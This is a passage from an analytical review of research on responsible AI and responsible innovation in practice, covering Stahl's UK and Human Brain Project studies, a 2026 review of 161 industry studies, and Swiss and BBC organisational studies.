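In the ten cases, the researchers could record only what people said about their organisations. From 2021, Stahl worked on two studies in which the researchers took part in the work they were studying. *Implementing responsible innovation* (Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, 2024) looked at digital research projects at UK universities. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) tested an EU checklist in a large brain research project. Nearly all the people studied were researchers, not staff of companies that use AI on customers or employees, so neither study can show whether such companies have changed since 2018.

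### Two projects studied from the inside

Responsible innovation is an approach in which researchers anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on it, include other people and respond to what they learn. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, adopted the approach early and paid for the research programme that Stahl and colleagues studied. Applicants to the programme had to include a section on responsible innovation in their proposals. The study therefore shows how the approach fares where people already expect it.

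Between July and September 2021, the team interviewed 14 people from this programme and a linked one: three senior academics, eight research fellows, a doctoral student, a research facilitator and a researcher at a partner organisation. Seven of them worked on two one-year projects whose members had volunteered for closer study. Members of each project filled in an online self-assessment and held a workshop with Moral-IT cards, which prompt discussion of ethical questions about a technology. Stahl and colleagues then summarised what each project was already doing and wrote questions to help its members make a fuller plan.

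One project developed a new method for finding out what consumers want from everyday goods such as packaged food. The method recorded how much leeway people had in their preferences, so that companies could design products acceptable to many of them. Stahl and colleagues asked whether the team was responsible for how companies later used the method, and whether it might work less fairly for some groups. The project's members found the exercises very time-consuming but, in hindsight, worthwhile, partly because the discussion helped them complete their application for ethics approval.

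The other project worked with an online counselling company on AI to help forum moderators find posts about problems such as bullying and self-harm. Using data from children under 13 raised the question of parental consent, and after the discussions the team and its partners decided to exclude such data. This solved the consent problem, but a system trained without younger children's posts may be worse at detecting when one of them is in trouble. The decision is the clearest practical result in the study, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that their work had "little immediate impact" on the projects.

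Interviewees said they were short of time, and the researchers saw the effects of this by taking part in the projects. They had planned two workshops with the projects but held only one. The consumer project had too little time left to carry out a new plan, so the researchers directed their questions at a possible follow-on project. The self-assessment, which people filled in alone, gave the researchers answers but not the reasoning behind them. They concluded that such tools help a team only if someone with experience guides the discussion.

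The researchers acknowledge that taking part also made them less detached. They belonged to the programme they were studying, it funded their work, and they wanted to strengthen responsible innovation in it. Several of the people they studied became co-authors. An advisory group of nine experts met three times, and the transcripts were analysed afresh by a colleague who had not attended the interviews and did not know who had been interviewed. These precautions help, but the team still had a strong incentive to find that programmes like its own are valuable.

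### The level between project and university

That is in fact their main conclusion. They sorted what helped and what hindered responsible innovation into three levels:

| Level | What helped | What hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or project | Seeing benefits such as better results and less harm; good communication with the people affected | Too little time; not understanding what the institution required |
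| Research programme | A shared culture; practical support and experience with tools; help in applying general rules to the field | Different timetables and expectations in universities and companies |
| University, funder or policy | Clear policies; funders' requirements | Unclear responsibilities and expectations |

A programme lasts for several years and the people running it know their field, whereas a year-long project ends before its members can gain much experience and a university's policies have to cover every subject from law to chemistry. A programme can offer training, pay for time before a project starts and after it ends, and maintain relationships with companies or user groups from one project to the next. Interviewees wanted much of this. They asked for concrete examples of what their institutions expected, for recognised time, and for someone whose job included running the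 discussions. One had tried to write a responsible innovation plan for an earlier funding proposal and had to guess what it should contain, because "There was no training."

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both projects belonged to programmes that already supported responsible innovation, and the researchers did not compare them with one without such support. Interviewees addressed many of their requests to universities and funders, but the researchers themselves judged that programmes were best placed to meet them. Partly because of this study, Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme running from 2023 to 2028, has since appointed people to lead this work and asks every project to name a contact for it. The nearest equivalent to a programme in a company might be a product group or business unit, but the study did not examine one.

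### What the EU checklist caught and missed

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year, EU-funded project with more than 100 partners that built computing infrastructure for brain research. In January 2021, ethics reviewers asked it to explain how its AI met the EU's criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach, who worked on ethics within the project, used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The EU expert group behind the 2019 ethics guidelines had written this list to turn seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency, into questions for developers. Stahl and Leach adapted it into an online survey, which they ran in October and November 2021.

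Few respondents reached the survey's ethical questions. Of the 115 whose answers they analysed, 75 said they did not work with AI. Another 26 said their AI system was not "significant", meaning that it was not designed to interact with people or make decisions in ways that affect them or society. The survey ended there for all 101. Many no doubt answered correctly, but they had to judge for themselves whether their work needed ethical scrutiny, and some were unsure whether the definition of AI covered it.

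Of the 14 who remained, eight thought their system could do damage if it failed or someone misused it, six thought it could affect people's work, and four said their training data might be biased or lack diversity. Only two saw a possible effect on privacy or related rights. The list prompted people to name risks, but their answers about what they were doing to reduce them were often weak. Several said that everything depended on the eventual application, or left the matter to the clinicians who would use the results. One, asked how ethics had entered the development of the system, answered only "GDPR". Another acknowledged that the data came from particular regions but denied that this raised any issue of diversity or discrimination.

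Some of these answers are reasonable at an early stage of research, since nobody can say whether an unfinished product is accessible to disabled users. But a researcher can always leave a problem to the next person, much as the data analysts in CS06 answered only to the insurer. Stahl and Leach also point out that the list is more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to do about them. For example, it includes a question about measures to make a system explainable but no guidance on how much explanation is enough.

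The way Stahl and Leach used the list may have contributed to the weak answers. The recommended approach is for mixed teams to discuss the questions after an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but Stahl and Leach sent a survey to individuals and made no separate rights assessment. They reply that other projects will be tempted to do the same, which is probably true, since the EU's research programme Horizon Europe strongly encourages applicants to use the list. The survey was originally a report to the funder, so respondents may have wanted to sound reassuring, and Stahl and Leach did not check the answers against the systems themselves. They recommend keeping the list as a prompt for reflection that feeds into risk management, design and regulation, but not relying on it alone.

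### A review of 161 studies of industry

For companies, the broadest comparison is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The most common methods in the studies were interviews (106), surveys (28) and workshops (26).

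The review covers only studies that included people who worked on AI in industry. It leaves out studies confined to public-sector developers, academic researchers, crowdworkers or users of AI systems. A study of the municipality in CS02 alone would therefore not have qualified, and the Human Brain Project survey probably would not have either. The review does not cite the two main papers on the ten cases, so its evidence is largely independent, although it includes a 2024 paper by four researchers who had worked on SHERPA.

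The sample is mostly Western, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. The reviewers put the share of papers with participants from the United States at around 80 per cent in one passage and at 38 per cent in another. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are not outsiders.

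### Awareness since 2018

Deng and colleagues report that studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Some believed that their work raised no ethical issues. Later studies much more often describe people who know about these issues and consider them important, even when they have no special responsibility for them.

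This seems to conflict with the ten cases, where Stahl and his colleagues found high awareness as early as 2018. Geography may explain part of the difference. The review finds consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often credit EU regulation, especially the GDPR, while people in the United States and the United Kingdom more often learned about the subject from company policies and public debate. The choice of interviewees matters too. The ten cases included managers, a compliance officer and an ethicist. The technologists in CS01, CS08 and CS09, whose main ethical concern was privacy, sound much like the developers in the early industry studies.

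The two bodies of evidence agree closely on privacy. It was the only issue to come up in all ten cases, and in the review it came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. This makes it less likely that privacy was prominent in 2018 only because of SHERPA's questions or because the GDPR took effect that year, though privacy law probably still influenced the later answers.

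Growth in awareness is harder to establish because most of the studies questioned different people in different companies. As companies created jobs in responsible AI, researchers could also recruit more people who were bound to know about it. The best evidence is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this is their impression, not a measurement of what their companies did.

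### New routines and tools

Technical measures have also expanded beyond the data protection described in the ten cases. The review's studies since 2023 describe companies that regularly test AI for unfair results, explain how their models reach decisions, and keep records of models and their failures. In the earlier studies, such work often depended on one motivated employee, and some teams discovered biases by accident. By 2024, good documentation counted towards some employees' performance targets.

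Much of this difference is due to timing. Microsoft, for instance, published its description of Fairlearn, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, in 2020, two years after the SHERPA interviews. Companies have also begun to include AI ethics in purchasing rules, product development and internal audits. The people Stahl and his colleagues interviewed in 2018 seldom connected it with such ordinary processes.

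However, some practitioners in the reviewed studies applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded sex, which often fails because other data can reveal the same information. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lacked the expertise or training they needed. The same shortage appeared in the ten cases, and the companies' new tools have arguably made it more serious, because a misunderstood test can give false confidence.

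### Money, responsibility and vague guidance

More than 120 papers also report that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 find the available guidance or tools too general for the task. These figures count papers, not companies, and can include papers in which only a few interviewees raised the problem. They still show that the obstacles are widespread and have persisted as awareness has grown.

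Two organisational studies outside the review found similar problems. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, held 11 interviews about Swiss organisations between June and September 2024, followed by a workshop with 13 people. They describe five kinds of obstacle: economic, organisational, conceptual and technical, cultural, and regulatory. Economic obstacles came up most often. Companies had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated how long it would take, and one interviewee could imagine a manager trying to get round ethical checks that threatened a favourite project.

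The interviewees included ethics consultants and a provider of AI compliance services, who make their living from the problems they described and may have overstated them. However, they also see more organisations than an ordinary employee does. Their complaint about cost matches what the agricultural company in CS03 had said about its customers six years earlier. One interviewee mocked companies that expect "some fancy privacy enhancing technology" to take care of everything, a criticism similar to Stahl's of relying on technical data protection.

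Cools held 22 expert interviews in 2023 about transparency and explainability at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (2026). The BBC had its own AI principles, but departments interpreted and applied them differently, and it was often unclear who was responsible for what. The BBC study tests the gap between principles and practice better than the ten cases could, because the BBC had chosen its principles itself. Stahl and his colleagues compared organisations with a catalogue that those organisations had not been asked to follow.

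Unclear responsibility also came up among the UK researchers in the 2024 study and among the Swiss organisations, where legal, IT and digital responsibility teams shared the work with little involvement from top management. Since these are very different kinds of organisation, the problem is unlikely to be limited to companies or to one country. It received less attention in the ten cases, perhaps because a research team that speaks to one or two people in an organisation is unlikely to notice disagreements between departments.

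The effect of regulation varies more. Deng and colleagues find that existing and expected laws help employees get money and support for ethical work, much as the Austrian government's funding condition may have done in CS10. Many Swiss organisations were waiting to see what others did. Some interviewees did not know whether they would have to follow the EU's AI Act or a Swiss version of it, and one considered the Act too vague to help financial companies. Date and country probably both contribute to the difference. Interviewees in 2018 were already subject to a privacy law, while the Swiss were anticipating a new law from the EU, to which Switzerland does not belong.

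Deng and colleagues report that start-ups have more trouble finding time and money for this work than large technology companies do. The start-up in CS10 looks like an exception, perhaps because of its public funding.

Most of the studies in the review deal with older kinds of AI, as the ten cases did. The few that look at generative AI add that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may know little about how the model was made, and the model's maker may never see how the product affects its users. CS06 had a simpler version of this problem, with responsibility split between the insurer and the company that analysed its data.
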